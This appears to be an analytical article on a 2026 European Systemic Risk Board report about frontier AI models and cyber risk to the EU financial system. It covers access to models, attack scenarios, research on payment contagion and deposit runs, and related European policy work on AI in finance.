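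Skill in testing models is another, cheaper kind of capability. Britain has no developer comparable to Anthropic or OpenAI, yet AISI was testing Mythos in April, five months before ENISA had access to Mythos 5. AISI already had specialists and test networks that were useful to the developers, and an EU body with similar expertise would have more to offer in negotiations. AISI's early access may also be partly due to Britain's close security ties with the United States.

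### What the AI Act can do

The AI Act applies to foreign developers as well as European ones. The ESRB says the Act covers general-purpose models once they are on the EU market or people in the EU use their output, and that this includes every model relevant to its report. Interpreting and enforcing the Act could therefore address some of the ESRB's concerns.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its stricter "systemic risk" class if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. The developer must test such a model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. This last duty is directly relevant to the ESRB's concern that attackers will obtain the models through leaks.

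The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In spring 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once these powers started, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, according to IAPP.

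ENISA got Mythos 5 about five weeks after the powers began. According to Techzine, Regnier attributed this to "constructive collaboration with Anthropic" and did not mention a legal order. The new powers may have helped the Commission in the negotiations, but the end of the export controls had also removed an obstacle a few weeks earlier. The timing alone therefore doesn't show how much the Act contributed.

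Even full enforcement of the Act would not give banks access to the models. The Commission can examine a model to see whether it complies with the Act or poses a systemic risk, but this doesn't entitle banks to use the model to scan their own software. The Act also doesn't oblige developers to sell in the EU, so a developer that finds the rules too burdensome could release its model there later than elsewhere, which would widen the gap the ESRB wants to close.

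The Act would also have been of little use against the June order. If the Commission had demanded access to Mythos 5 that month, Anthropic would have had to choose between a European fine and criminal penalties in the United States. EU law can pressure a company that is free to grant access, but when the US government forbids it, the EU has to negotiate with that government.

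## The report's three hypothetical scenarios

The ESRB ends its report with three hypothetical scenarios, and in all of them European defenders lack authorised access to models as good as the attackers'. In one, criminals rob small firms; in another, states spy on large banks; and in the last, a state attacks payment systems. The ESRB gives no probabilities for the scenarios, calls them simplified examples, and says they do not predict how events would escalate. They are mainly useful for showing how a cyberattack might become a financial problem, and research on payments and deposits can test parts of that explanation.

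### Criminals attack small firms

In the theft scenario, organised criminals and some state-linked groups use frontier AI models to make money by stealing assets, ordering large transfers or using ransomware. They target small and medium-sized banks, non-bank financial firms and crypto companies, which have weaker defences and hold assets that thieves can move quickly.

Models with limited abilities appear for sale on the dark web, though it is unclear whether they are genuine. Some European firms try unauthorised models with little success, and the EU organises no joint response.

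The direct losses stay local. Most banks lose little, and only one goes into resolution, the EU's procedure for dealing with a failing bank. Non-bank firms absorb most of their losses, but several crypto companies suffer catastrophic damage and some go bankrupt.

The wider effect comes from customers, who move money from small banks to large ones because they fear an attack on their own bank. Some money also leaves the EU's non-bank firms for foreign ones. Rating agencies then downgrade the smaller firms, which makes their funding more expensive and drives out more money. A well-defended small bank could lose deposits this way without being attacked. But large EU banks receive much of the money, so the EU banking system as a whole loses much less than its small banks do.

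### States spy on large banks and authorities

In the spying scenario, a few highly capable states have the best models, thanks to military contracts and close ties with the developers. Their intelligence services break into large EU banks, central banks and supervisors to gain information and a long-term advantage. Within three months, they have several footholds in most of these institutions. The banks notice anomalies but mostly dismiss them as noise. The ECB and several national central banks see more sophisticated attacks but remain convinced that none has succeeded.

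The financial system keeps running, and the harm builds up slowly as European secrets reach foreign companies. For example, a foreign bank that knows the lowest fee a European rival will accept for a deal can bid slightly less. Over many such deals, EU banks earn less and lose market share. Stolen customer data could also damage public trust.

Intruders could plausibly stay undetected for a long time. *Cyber Risk in the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) cites IBM figures showing that financial firms took more than half a year on average to identify a breach. The step from spying to commercial advantage is less convincing, because intelligence services would have to pass secrets to companies often enough to shift market shares without exposing the operation, and the ESRB gives no example of this in finance.

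The mild outcome also depends on the intruders' aims staying the same. A spy who can read a bank's records may also be able to corrupt them. The ESRB says elsewhere in the report that attackers could use such access to steal data over a long period or to cause large-scale disruption.

### A state attacks payment and settlement systems

In the disruption scenario, a state obtains a fully working copy of one AI model. The state wants to disrupt the financial system and destroy public confidence, so it looks for ways into payment, clearing and settlement systems and the most important financial institutions. Analysts expect the model to leak within months, but they wrongly conclude that the state will use it mainly against the defence industry, energy and water supplies.

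Operators of the payment and settlement systems detect some intrusions but miss the more sophisticated ones, and the EU has no common way to share the signs of such an attack. Eventually the state can no longer hide its use of the model and fears that the model will leak. It therefore attacks early, with whatever access it has gained, and starts a disinformation campaign at the same time. It also leaks the model so that criminals and activists join in. Backup arrangements cannot cope with so many failures at once, and the financial system suffers severe short-term and long-term damage.

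The ESRB describes this attacker inconsistently. It lists "second-tier" states as the threat, but the narrative has a "highly capable nation state". A second-tier attacker fits the ESRB's argument better, because it might need the new AI model to attack payment systems at all, while a highly capable state could probably do so without it.

| Scenario | Who has the model | What is lost | Systemic outcome? |
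| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft from small firms | Criminals, perhaps in a limited version | Money, then customers' confidence | No, though small firms lose funding |
| Spying on large banks and authorities | A few highly capable states | Secrecy, then market share | No immediate disruption |
| Disruption of payments and settlement | One state, then criminals and activists | Service and public confidence | Yes |

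### When a large bank cannot pay

The ESRB cites no quantitative research on how an attack would spread through the financial system. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, provide the most detailed estimates. They used a year of actual Fedwire payments from 2018, when the network carried about $2.8 trillion a day. They assumed that, for one day, an attack left one of the five busiest banks able to receive payments but not send them, while every other bank paid as usual. They counted a bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves fell far enough below their usual level.

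In an invented example of the mechanism, banks A, B and C each start the day with €10 billion. A owes B €8 billion, B owes C €8 billion and C owes A €8 billion, so on a normal day each also ends with €10 billion. If A can't send its payment but B and C still send theirs, A ends the day with €18 billion and B with €2 billion. B could protect itself by not paying C, but then C ends the day with €2 billion instead. If C also stops paying, all three keep their €10 billion, but none of the €24 billion in payments goes through.

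In the real data, an attack on one of the top five banks impaired 6% of institutions on average. Because these included some very large banks, they held 38% of bank assets, excluding the bank under attack. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), puts the average at 31% of the network. The same method gives an impact about 50% greater for February and March 2020, when the pandemic hit markets, than for the rest of that year.

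When Eisenbach and colleagues let banks hold back payments to protect themselves, the number of impaired banks barely changed, but the missed payments could exceed two and a half times daily US GDP. As in the example, holding back payments mostly shifts the shortage from one bank to another, while fewer people and companies get paid.

Several of their results are directly relevant to the disruption scenario. If an attack lasted five days, the average shortfall would grow from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth. An attacker who knew the worst day to hit a particular large bank could increase the impairment by 38%, so a state that had first spied on the payment system could do more damage. The private systems CHIPS and CLS offset payments against each other, so banks need much less cash to use them. If these systems failed, banks might have to move their payments to Fedwire,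 which would require extra payments worth about three times their daily reserves.

The theft scenario also has some support. Eisenbach and colleagues looked for groups of small banks whose combined failure to pay would impair at least one of the largest institutions. Such a group existed on 9% of days among banks with under $10 billion in assets, and on 40% of days among banks with under $50 billion. This makes the ESRB's worry about the weakest link more plausible than the size of any one small bank would suggest. However, the researchers searched for the right combination of banks, and criminals who chose banks because they were easy to steal from would rarely choose that combination.

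An impaired bank in this research is short of cash for a day but has not failed. It may be able to borrow from the central bank, whose response the main calculation leaves out. The estimates also assume that an attack succeeds and do not include the probability of that happening. They are strong evidence that a single attack could disrupt much of the American payment system within a day, but weaker evidence that it would cause a financial crisis. They may not apply to the euro area, where the pattern of payments and reserves is different.

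### Cyber runs

A cyber run is a rush of withdrawals by customers who fear losing access to their money. Moving funds after repeated disruptions can be sensible for an individual customer, although the ESRB describes it as irrational. A company may be sure that its bank is solvent and still withdraw money because it has to pay wages on Friday. Deposit insurance, which covers €100,000 per customer at each EU bank, protects people if the bank fails but does not give them access to their money during an outage.

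In *Cyber Runs*, Duffie and Younger (2019) examined whether large American banks could survive a cyber run. They studied twelve institutions that together held $2.8 trillion in wholesale deposits, which come from companies, funds and other organisations. The banks' cash and other assets that they could sell quickly were worth about 78% of those deposits. About a third of these assets were reserves at the Federal Reserve, available at once, and most of the rest were government and mortgage bonds.

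Duffie and Younger then modelled three runs on a typical large bank, each lasting 30 days with the heaviest withdrawals at the start.

| Share of wholesale deposits withdrawn in 30 days | Result for a typical large bank |
| --- | --- |
| 24%, in line with existing liquidity rules | It has enough cash |
| 50% | It has enough cash |
| 75% | It runs moderately short for a time |

In the worst case, the bank is short of cash mainly because it can't sell its bonds fast enough. It could close the gap by borrowing against them, from the market or from the Federal Reserve. In 1985, for example, the Federal Reserve lent $23 billion to the Bank of New York after a software failure stopped it from delivering securities it had promised. Custody banks, which hold securities for investors, were more exposed because their liquid assets covered only about half of their wholesale deposits.

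Duffie and Younger call their withdrawal rates highly conjectural, and a real run could be faster. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, some money market funds for institutions lost more than 10% of their assets in one day. A bank that lost 10% of its remaining wholesale deposits each day would lose half of the original total within a week.

Attacked banks might also lose deposits more slowly than this suggests. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that a bank whose payment systems are down can't pay out withdrawals, so customers gain less by withdrawing first. But uncertainty about how far the attack had spread could start runs on parts of the bank that were still working, or on other banks.

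Even if every large bank had enough cash, payments could slow down badly. Five banks originate more than 60% of the payments in the ACH, the American network that carries many wages and bills. Customers may hesitate to send money through a bank they suspect has been hacked. Duffie and Younger suggest an "emergency payment node", a simple bank that stays closed in normal times and opens in a crisis to process payments for selected financial firms. It would be expensive to keep ready, and it could speed up a run by giving depositors a safe place to move their money. To reduce that risk, they suggest that the node pay no interest and limit opening balances.

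### Deposits after real attacks

Barbosa, Chen and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tracked deposits at American banks for up to eight quarters after cyberattacks between 2014 and 2022 to see how customers had responded. Their analysis, a chapter of the IMF's April 2024 report on global financial stability, allowed for each bank's characteristics and for changes that affected all banks in the same quarter. Attacks occurred in about 1% of the quarterly observations, according to the online annex, the IMF's *Cyber Risk* (2024).

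The outflows were modest overall but larger at smaller banks, defined as the bottom two-thirds by deposits. Their retail and wholesale deposits were each about 5% lower roughly six quarters after an attack. A bank with €1 billion in deposits would have about €50 million less after a year and a half, which is a gradual outflow rather than a run. Barbosa and colleagues found that no significant cyber run had yet occurred.

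This drift is close to what the ESRB describes in its theft scenario, and it could worsen if attacks became more frequent. A bank with a 1% chance of being attacked each quarter suffers an attack about once in 25 years. If attacks were ten times as common, it would suffer one about every two and a half years, and a small bank might have little time to win back customers before the next. The effect of each attack might also change, because customers could get used to attacks or lose patience with a bank that kept suffering them.

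But the IMF figures cannot show whether customers also leave small banks that have not been attacked, which is an important step in the theft scenario. The method removes changes common to all banks in a quarter, so it would miss much of a general loss of confidence.

The IMF also tested how large an outflow 88 big banks around the world could take before their liquid assets fell below the regulatory minimum. About 60% of the banks would fall below it if they lost a quarter of their retail deposits, and about 20% if they lost a quarter of their wholesale deposits. Falling below the minimum would worry supervisors and perhaps other depositors, though it doesn't make a bank insolvent.

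An outflow of a quarter would be much larger than anything the IMF found after a cyberattack. The closest case it cites is Bulgaria's First Investment Bank, which suffered a run on 10% of its retail deposits in June 2014. The run followed false emails and social media rumours that the bank was short of cash, while another Bulgarian bank was already in trouble. It began without anyone disabling the bank's systems, which supports the ESRB's decision to include disinformation in its disruption scenario.

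### The lack of a precedent

No cyber incident had caused a systemic financial crisis by April 2024, according to Barbosa and colleagues, and the ESRB does not name one since. In December 2023, a ransomware attack on the cloud supplier Trellance caused outages at 60 American credit unions without endangering the wider system. Banks hold liquid assets and can borrow from central banks, so it is reasonable to doubt that the next attack will cause a systemic crisis.

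The ESRB replies that past incidents stayed local because attacks were costly, seldom succeeded and seldom overlapped, and that frontier AI models may change these conditions. It adds that few attackers aimed at the financial system as a whole.

The best evidence concerns the cost of attacks. Tests have already shown that the models can attack company networks and software cheaply. In May 2026 the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said that current models exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, at "significantly higher speed, greater scale, and lower cost", according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). If lower costs make attacks more common, more of them will overlap by chance.

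It is less clear that more attacks on well-defended institutions will succeed, because the AISI range had no active defenders. The models also do little to change attackers' motives. Criminals profit from a working financial system, and the most capable states could presumably have attacked European payment systems before 2026 if they had wanted to. The models make the most difference to hostile states and groups that wanted to cause such damage but lacked the skill.

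The risk of very large losses was also rising before these models appeared. Barbosa and colleagues estimate that, in a typical country in their sample, the largest loss a financial firm would suffer from a cyber incident in a once-a-decade bad year rose from about $285 million in 2017 to $2.2 billion in 2021. These statistical estimates are based on few extreme cases, but they are another reason not to take much comfort from the past record.

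Banks can spend more on defence, but the ESRB warns that this takes money away from their main business and makes them less profitable. *Cybersecurity and financial stability* (Anand, Duley and Gai, 2026) uses a theoretical model of a contest between banks and attackers, and finds a related trade-off between protection against attacks and resilience. Repeated attacks could therefore weaken banks even if most of the attacks failed.

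### What has to go wrong

All three scenarios assume that defenders lack comparable models, but this was already less true by December 2026. Anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3 since August, and ENISA has had Mythos 5 since September. In the theft scenario, criminals no longer need to buy a doubtful model on the dark web, but banks can use the same free model to check their own systems. Small banks may not have the staff to do so, which makes theft from small firms the most plausible of the three scenarios. The least certain step in that scenario is still customers leaving banks that have not been attacked.

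The spying scenario requires states to have models that stay well ahead of those the public can use. That is possible, since the leading developers have stronger models they have not released. The intruders must also stay hidden in most large banks for a long time and find a way to gain commercially from what they learn.

The disruption scenario requires the most things to go wrong. The state must obtain the model, analysts must misjudge its plans, the intrusions must go largely undetected and the backup systems must fail. Even if each had a 50% chance and they were independent, all four would happen only about 6% of the time. But they are linked, because a state with a much better model would find it easier to stay hidden and to defeat the backups. The leak at the end of the scenario would do less extra damage now that criminals can already download a capable model.

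The outcome of the disruption scenario depends most on the backup systems. If they worked and the records stayed intact, the attack might do no more lasting harm than the Bank of England's outage of August 2023.

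## How the report fits with other European work on cyber risk and AI in finance

In February 2020, the ESRB first set out how a cyberattack might grow into a financial crisis, and the July report builds on that work. Since 2024, European authorities have also studied the danger that banks and investors who rely on AI in their own business could all make the same mistake at once. The July report takes little from those studies, although the two dangers overlap wherever many firms depend on one AI supplier.

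### The 2020 model of a cyber crisis

The ESRB's *Systemic cyber risk* (2020) came from a group the ESRB set up in 2017 to look for weaknesses common to its members. The group named three features that together distinguish cyber risk from other operational risks: the speed and scale at which an incident can spread, and the possible intent behind it. Unlike a fire in a data centre, which starts at random and stays in one building, malicious software can reach connected firms in several countries within hours, and its makers can time it to do the most harm.

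The group also built a four-stage model. The context is the situation before the incident, including any weaknesses in firms' systems. The shock is the technical and business damage when the incident begins. Amplification is the spread of that damage through shared systems, unpaid debts or fear. The last stage is the systemic event, when the financial system can no longer absorb the shock.

The attack on ION went through the first three stages. The context was the reliance of ION's clients on one company's software, the shock was the shutdown, and the amplification was the delayed reports. The attack did not reach the last stage because the financial system absorbed the disruption.

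The group's main question was what separates a severe outage from a crisis. It concluded that an incident becomes systemic when it spreads beyond operations and damages finances and confidence. This happens only when either the disruption to essential services or the losses, actual or expected, exceed what the system can absorb.

In 2020, the ESRB worried most about shocks that destroy, encrypt or alter data about value, such as account balances. It thought that customers might start a run even if they only believed the records could not be recovered.

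Extra capital would not restore a bank's lost records. The ESRB wrote that "the cyber equivalent of capital buffers is preparedness and resilience". It suggested looking further at data vaulting, in which a bank keeps a protected copy of essential records so that it can restore its accounts.

### What the July report keeps and adds

The July report keeps the concern with speed, scale and intent, and the idea that a loss of confidence turns an outage into a crisis. It isn't organised around the four stages, but most of its new points fit into them.

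| Stage | In the 2020 model | What the July report adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | Closely connected firms with weaknesses in their systems | More attackers, more known vulnerabilities and less time to patch |
| Shock | A severe incident, above all damage to records | Many incidents close together, and outages caused by hurried patching |
| Amplification | Shared systems and falling trust | Unequal access to AI models between countries and firms |
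| Systemic event | The system cannot absorb the shock | Repeated smaller disruptions can have the same result |

The falling cost of attacks is only partly new. The ESRB observed in 2020 that tools once available only to states were reaching criminals at little or no cost. But criminals still needed the skill to adapt those tools to a particular bank. Frontier AI models are a bigger change than another free tool because they can do part of that skilled work.

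The most important addition is the idea that disruptions can accumulate. Suppose, with invented figures, that one serious incident in 1,000 goes through all four stages. With ten serious incidents a year, the chance of at least one crisis is about 1% a year, and with 100 it is nearly 10%. If shared suppliers also doubled the chance that each incident becomes a crisis, the annual chance with 100 incidents would be about 18%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because many of the extra attacks would hit small firms and be less likely to spread than the average attack today. Still, AI could raise systemic risk in this way without making any single attack worse.

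The July report's main text concentrates on vulnerabilities, outages and access to models, and covers altered or destroyed records only briefly. That is a weakness, because the 2020 work gave good reason to think that damaged records are more dangerous than a short outage. Faster patching helps keep attackers out, but a bank needs a clean copy of its records to recover if attackers have already altered them.

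### A framework for coordinating in a crisis

The ESRB concluded in 2020 that authorities would have to coordinate quickly and give the public a consistent message. On 2 December 2021 the General Board adopted Recommendation ESRB/2021/17 after finding a gap in the existing arrangements for a serious cross-border incident, as Finextra's *ESAs establish framework to strengthen coordination in case of systemic cyber incidents* explains. It asked the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) to develop a pan-European systemic cyber incident coordination framework (EU-SCICF). The pandemic had made the subject more pressing, and the number of cyber incidents banks reported to the ECB rose by 54% between 2019 and 2020, according to A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Publishes Recommendation on Pan-European Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination* (2022).

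Without such a framework, national authorities could make a cyberattack more damaging by giving banks conflicting instructions. In a hypothetical case, ransomware hits a payments company at six in the morning, and banks in twelve member states use its software. The Dutch authorities tell their banks to disconnect. The Italian authorities have heard that the attack affects only one product, so they tell their banks to stay connected. By nine o'clock, the attack has not spread any further, but Dutch banks are refusing payments from Italian ones, and Italian customers conclude that their own banks are infected. The ESRB (2022) argued in the Recommendation that poor coordination could amplify a shock in this way by eroding trust in the financial system.

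The framework is meant to get the authorities to consult each other early enough to avoid giving conflicting orders. In July 2023 the ESAs, the ECB and the member states each named a main point of contact. A year later, in ESMA's *ESAs establish framework to strengthen coordination in case of systemic cyber incidents* (2024), the ESAs announced they would start putting the framework into practice. They planned a permanent secretariat, a forum where authorities would test the arrangements between crises, and a crisis group to coordinate their actions in an emergency.

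In the invented case, the contact points could work out within an hour or two which product the attackers had hit, then agree on whether banks should disconnect and what to tell the public. Each authority would still give its own orders, because the framework supplements the EU's existing arrangements for cyber incidents rather than replacing them, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Recommendation of the ESRB on a pan-European systemic cyber incident coordination framework* (2022).

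The ESRB published the Recommendation in January 2022 together with a report, *Mitigating systemic cyber risk*, which explains the framework's design and proposes a wider strategy for the whole system. The ESRB later developed that strategy in a report on practical tools, which Finadium's *ESRB proposes operational policy tools for pan-European cyber resilience* summarises. The tools fall into three groups: those that gather and share information about incidents, those that coordinate the response, and emergency and backup systems that keep essential services running.

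This work is closely relevant to the July 2026 report, in which the ESRB repeatedly calls for coordination at EU level. Yet the report's main text does not discuss the framework, and two of its three scenarios assume that the EU has no joint response or no common way of sharing warning signs. The ESRB could more usefully have explained how well the framework was working and what it still lacked. The pace of the work is also a concern, because more than two and a half years passed between the adoption of the Recommendation and the ESAs' announcement, while the defenders' head start with Mythos Preview lasted about four months.

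### Early concerns about banks' own use of AI

The work on AI in finance began from a different question, how AI could help or harm financial stability. The ECB published an analysis of this in May 2024. That September, Lagarde (2024) cited two concerns from it in *Technology as a new frontier for macroprudential policy*. If only a few companies supply AI, some could become too big to fail, so governments would have to rescue them to protect everyone who depends on them. Widespread use of AI could also encourage herding, in which many investors make the same trades at the same time.

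Lagarde used the CrowdStrike outage to illustrate dependence on a few suppliers, and warned that a hostile state could cause havoc if it found one critical weakness in the financial system. She also discussed AI in the speech, as something that banks and authorities use, but did not raise the possibility that attackers might use it to find such a weakness.

She also said that larger financial buffers "are not always the right answer". She wanted authorities to use AI to analyse supervisory data, and had asked EU lawmakers to remove obstacles to sharing such data between the ESRB and the ESAs.

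### The expert committee's report of December 2025

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, gave a much fuller account. They wrote it for the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, which provides expert advice to the Board. They compared eleven existing features of AI, and two possible future ones, with five sources of systemic risk:

- **Liquidity mismatch:** a bank owes money that depositors can withdraw today but has lent it out for years.
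- **Common exposure:** many firms are vulnerable to the same event.
- **Interconnectedness:** one firm's failure damages others through their links with it.
- **Lack of substitutability:** customers of a failed service have nowhere else to go.
- **Leverage:** borrowing magnifies losses. A fund with €10 million of its own and €90 million of borrowed money loses half of its own money if its investments fall by 5%.

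The ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025) singles out five of the eleven features as ones that might significantly amplify systemic risk: concentration, model uniformity, speed, overreliance and the difficulty of monitoring AI.

A hypothetical market shows how the five work together. Fifty investment funds each hold €1 billion of the same bond and use AI to decide when to sell. Buyers will take about €10 billion of the bond in a day without a large fall in price.

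The first step is concentration, because advanced models cost so much to build that only a few companies build them. Most of the fifty funds end up with products based on the same model, which leads to model uniformity. If the funds had fifty different models, five of them might sell in response to bad news, and the market could easily absorb €5 billion in sales. If they all relied on one model, all fifty would try to sell a total of €50 billion, and the price would collapse.

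The collapse is harder to stop because the funds sell within seconds, before anyone can check whether the model has misread the news. The lower price then forces funds that invest borrowed money to sell other investments, which spreads the fall to other markets.

The funds were so exposed because their managers relied too heavily on the model. It had done well for years, so they trusted it with larger positions and checked it less. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research showing that people can trust algorithms blindly but, after a mistake, abandon them faster than they would a human adviser who made the same one. The funds might therefore all drop the model at once and be left without a replacement.

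Nobody stepped in earlier because monitoring was difficult. A supervisor could see that fifty funds each held a modest amount of one bond, but not that a single model controlled all fifty. Cecchetti and colleagues link the difficulty of monitoring to all five sources of systemic risk, and link no other feature to as many.

There is little evidence that AI has already caused trouble of this kind. Cecchetti and colleagues note that flash crashes, sudden price falls driven by fast automated trading, have so far reversed quickly and affected few institutions. They also cite a spring 2023 survey of 85 EU banks, in which most were neither using AI for the listed purposes nor planning to do so soon. They acknowledge that the survey was probably out of date by the time they wrote.

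Their ranking of the features also needs care. The summary lists them "in order of importance", but the main text says that the table behind the list takes no account of how intense each risk is. A feature linked to two sources of systemic risk could therefore be more dangerous than one linked to four. (The summary started as a draft by Google's NotebookLM, which the researchers say they edited extensively.)

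This affects the comparison with the July report, because malicious use comes only seventh on the list. Cecchetti and colleagues write that AI could give hostile states cyber weapons that are more potent, harder to detect and quicker to deploy, and they mention attacks on payment systems and clearing houses. But when they explain how malicious use creates systemic risk, they mostly discuss manipulating investors, for example by persuading people to buy something and then betting against it. They do not connect malicious use with the lack of substitutes for payment systems, which is central to the ESRB's argument in July. Seventh place is therefore poor evidence that cyberattacks matter less than the other risks.

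### Different problems, different remedies

Cecchetti and colleagues think financial authorities can manage most of these risks by adjusting the tools they already have.

| Proposal | What it would do in the example of the fifty funds |
| --- | --- |
| Broader circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price move | Give people time to check the model before more funds sell |
| Higher capital and liquidity requirements | Leave banks that lent to the funds better able to absorb losses |
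| Faster central bank lending | Help sound institutions that need cash within hours |
| Labels on products that use AI | Let investors see how many funds depend on it |
| "Skin in the game" for AI suppliers | Make the supplier share the losses from a bad model |
| "Level of sophistication" rules for users | Keep out funds that do not understand the model |

The last two are the least developed. A supplier can share losses only if the law makes clear who is responsible for an AI system's decisions, and Cecchetti and colleagues accept that it is often unclear. They also want competition and consumer protection policies to deal with concentrated supply and hidden risks.

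They say supervisors are in an "arms race" with the firms they oversee, and should ideally build their own AI systems and share the cost across borders. But they concede in a footnote that authorities never entered such a race over high-frequency trading, with no apparent harm to the system. They reply that AI is spreading much more widely, which is reasonable but doesn't settle how much supervisors need to spend.

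They also describe DORA's oversight of critical suppliers too narrowly, as limited to cloud computing. The official list of 19 suppliers includes data companies and consultancies.

Cecchetti and colleagues were fairly confident in existing tools, whereas the ESRB said seven months later that no fully effective framework exists. The arrival of the new models in spring 2026 partly explains the difference, but the two texts are also about different problems. Circuit breakers can interrupt a wave of selling, and capital can absorb trading losses, but neither can remove an intruder from a payment system. Cecchetti and colleagues did suggest that capital rules should take account of more frequent and sophisticated cyberattacks. They also acknowledged that such attacks, along with concentration and model uniformity, might require changes beyond the current framework.

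### An expert report and a formal warning

The July report also has more official standing than the work of Cecchetti and colleagues, which is the advice of named experts and which no authority has to act on or reply to. The General Board approved the July report's publication, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) notes. The Warning ranks higher still because it is a formal act of the Board. A recommendation such as ESRB/2021/17 carries the most force, because the authorities it addresses must report what they have done or explain why they have not acted.

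A formal warning therefore shows that Europe's central bankers collectively take a danger seriously, but it doesn't necessarily mean the evidence is stronger. Cecchetti and colleagues draw on a large academic literature, while the July report depends heavily on reported capabilities and on one test. A committee of experts can also explore risks that may never materialise, whereas the Board has reason to save its warnings for dangers it considers pressing. The Board may have issued no warning about herding only because it thought that risk could wait.

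### Lagarde and the ECB since the summer

Lagarde's public statements moved towards cyber risk during 2026. In Venice in June, about a week before the Board adopted the Warning, she said that AI could trigger financial crises and called for international rules modelled on those against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to The Next Web (2026). Those treaties gave hostile governments a shared set of rules, so the comparison is useful in that respect. But inspectors can look for uranium and the plants that enrich it, while anyone can copy an open-weight model without leaving a trace, so such rules would work better for models that their makers have not yet released.

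On 1 October Lagarde brought the two subjects together in her speech *Where AI risks meet* (ECB, 2026) at the ESRB's annual conference. She named financial markets, cyber resilience and geopolitics as three areas of risk, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde’dan yapay zeka uyarısı*. She was concerned that AI agents acting without human supervision could magnify shocks and distort prices in financial markets.

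By then, banks had adopted AI widely. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that nearly nine in ten significant institutions, the large euro area banks that the ECB supervises directly, were using generative AI. In a recent survey, seven in ten EU securities firms expected to invest more in AI. The 2023 survey covered different banks and specific uses of AI, so these figures are not directly comparable with it, but the growth is clearly large.

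A bank can use AI without depending on it, however. Lagarde said that most current uses involve little autonomy. A bank whose staff draft letters with a chatbot counts as a user, but the chatbot cannot start a wave of selling. She also said that agents were beginning to gain more discretion, including over trading strategies and the search for weaknesses in the systems that trading relies on. Searching for such weaknesses is a cyber task, so the same kind of agent can raise concerns about both cyber risk and trading.

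The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* treats the subjects in two separate studies, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026) and Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026). In the foreword, the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, connects the two subjects, writing that rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a small group of suppliers both increase operational risk.

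The ECB's emphasis varies. The headline of the review's overview mentions AI companies' share prices, government finances and geopolitical tensions, but not cyber risk. Yet in the same week Lagarde called cyber threats amplified by AI her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026). The two positions are compatible if she was stressing "immediate", since a fall in share prices could do more damage overall while a cyberattack could come with less notice.

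### Which danger should come first

The best reason to put cyber risk first is that it is more immediate. Attackers can already download a model that turns published patches into working attacks, and banks cannot patch within hours. Dangerous herding would require many firms to hand important decisions to similar models, and most had not done so by autumn 2026. Cecchetti and colleagues found that only a few investment funds advertised their use of AI. Another reason is that attackers look for the weakest point and adapt when a defence works, while a badly designed trading model does harm only when market conditions expose its flaw.

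The opposing case is that common exposures and borrowed money have caused many financial crises, including the one that led the EU to create the ESRB, while no cyberattack has yet caused one. Herding may also be harder to notice in advance. Firms must report serious cyber incidents, so supervisors can see when attacks are increasing, but reliance on a single model can grow for years without a reportable incident. By the time the model fails, firms may have dismissed the people who used to do its work.

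Dependence on one AI provider can create several risks at once. Suppose that the forty banks in the earlier example all use one company's AI model to detect fraudulent payments. An error in the model could block honest customers at every bank, an attacker could disable it, or a foreign government could cut off access, as the United States did with Fable 5 in June. Supervisors might classify these as three separate risks, but a tested substitute would help with all of them. The Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Working together against new AI-enhanced cyber threats* similarly argues that if much of the financial system relies on the same models, cloud services and suppliers, a single attack could at worst spread through the whole system.

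Defending against cyberattacks can make herding worse. If all forty banks check their software with the same AI model, they will tend to miss the same vulnerabilities. This concern is realistic because newer models kept finding flaws in Firefox that earlier ones had missed. Automated responses carry a similar risk, since one false alarm from an agent that every bank uses could take all forty offline at once. Banks that trust the agent may also no longer have enough staff to overrule it.

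The ESRB was therefore right to treat cyber risk as the more urgent problem in 2026, but it should also have applied its own committee's work to the defences it wants banks to adopt. The July report identifies concentration among AI suppliers as a risk, but it does not consider what happens if banks' defensive models share blind spots or make the same mistakes. A large bank could reduce that risk by checking its most important code with models from two developers and by requiring a person to approve any automatic disconnection of its payment systems. Waiting for approval would, however, give a real intruder more time.

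## What the ESRB asked of authorities, firms and the EU

The ESRB's requests are in the Warning and the press release. The report describes risks and recommends almost nothing, although the ESRB mentions "policy options" in it twice. The ESRB comes closest to a recommendation when it says that extending industry schemes is worth considering and that enforcing the AI Act could address some of its concerns. It also puts digital autonomy outside the report's scope, although its Board called on the EU for strategic autonomy the same day.

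### Supervisors and central banks

The ESRB's broadest request is that authorities take the risk into account, each within its own powers. It wants its members to consider the models both when they supervise individual firms and when they make policy for the whole financial system, excluding monetary policy. For example, a supervisor could inspect a bank's patching earlier than planned or ask more questions after an outage.

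The ESRB is firmer about payment and settlement systems and other financial market infrastructures. It says their supervisors "should adopt measures" to protect them adequately, but doesn't specify which. This request partly applies to some of the central bankers on the Board, because the ECB and the euro area's national central banks run T2, the main system for large payments in euros.

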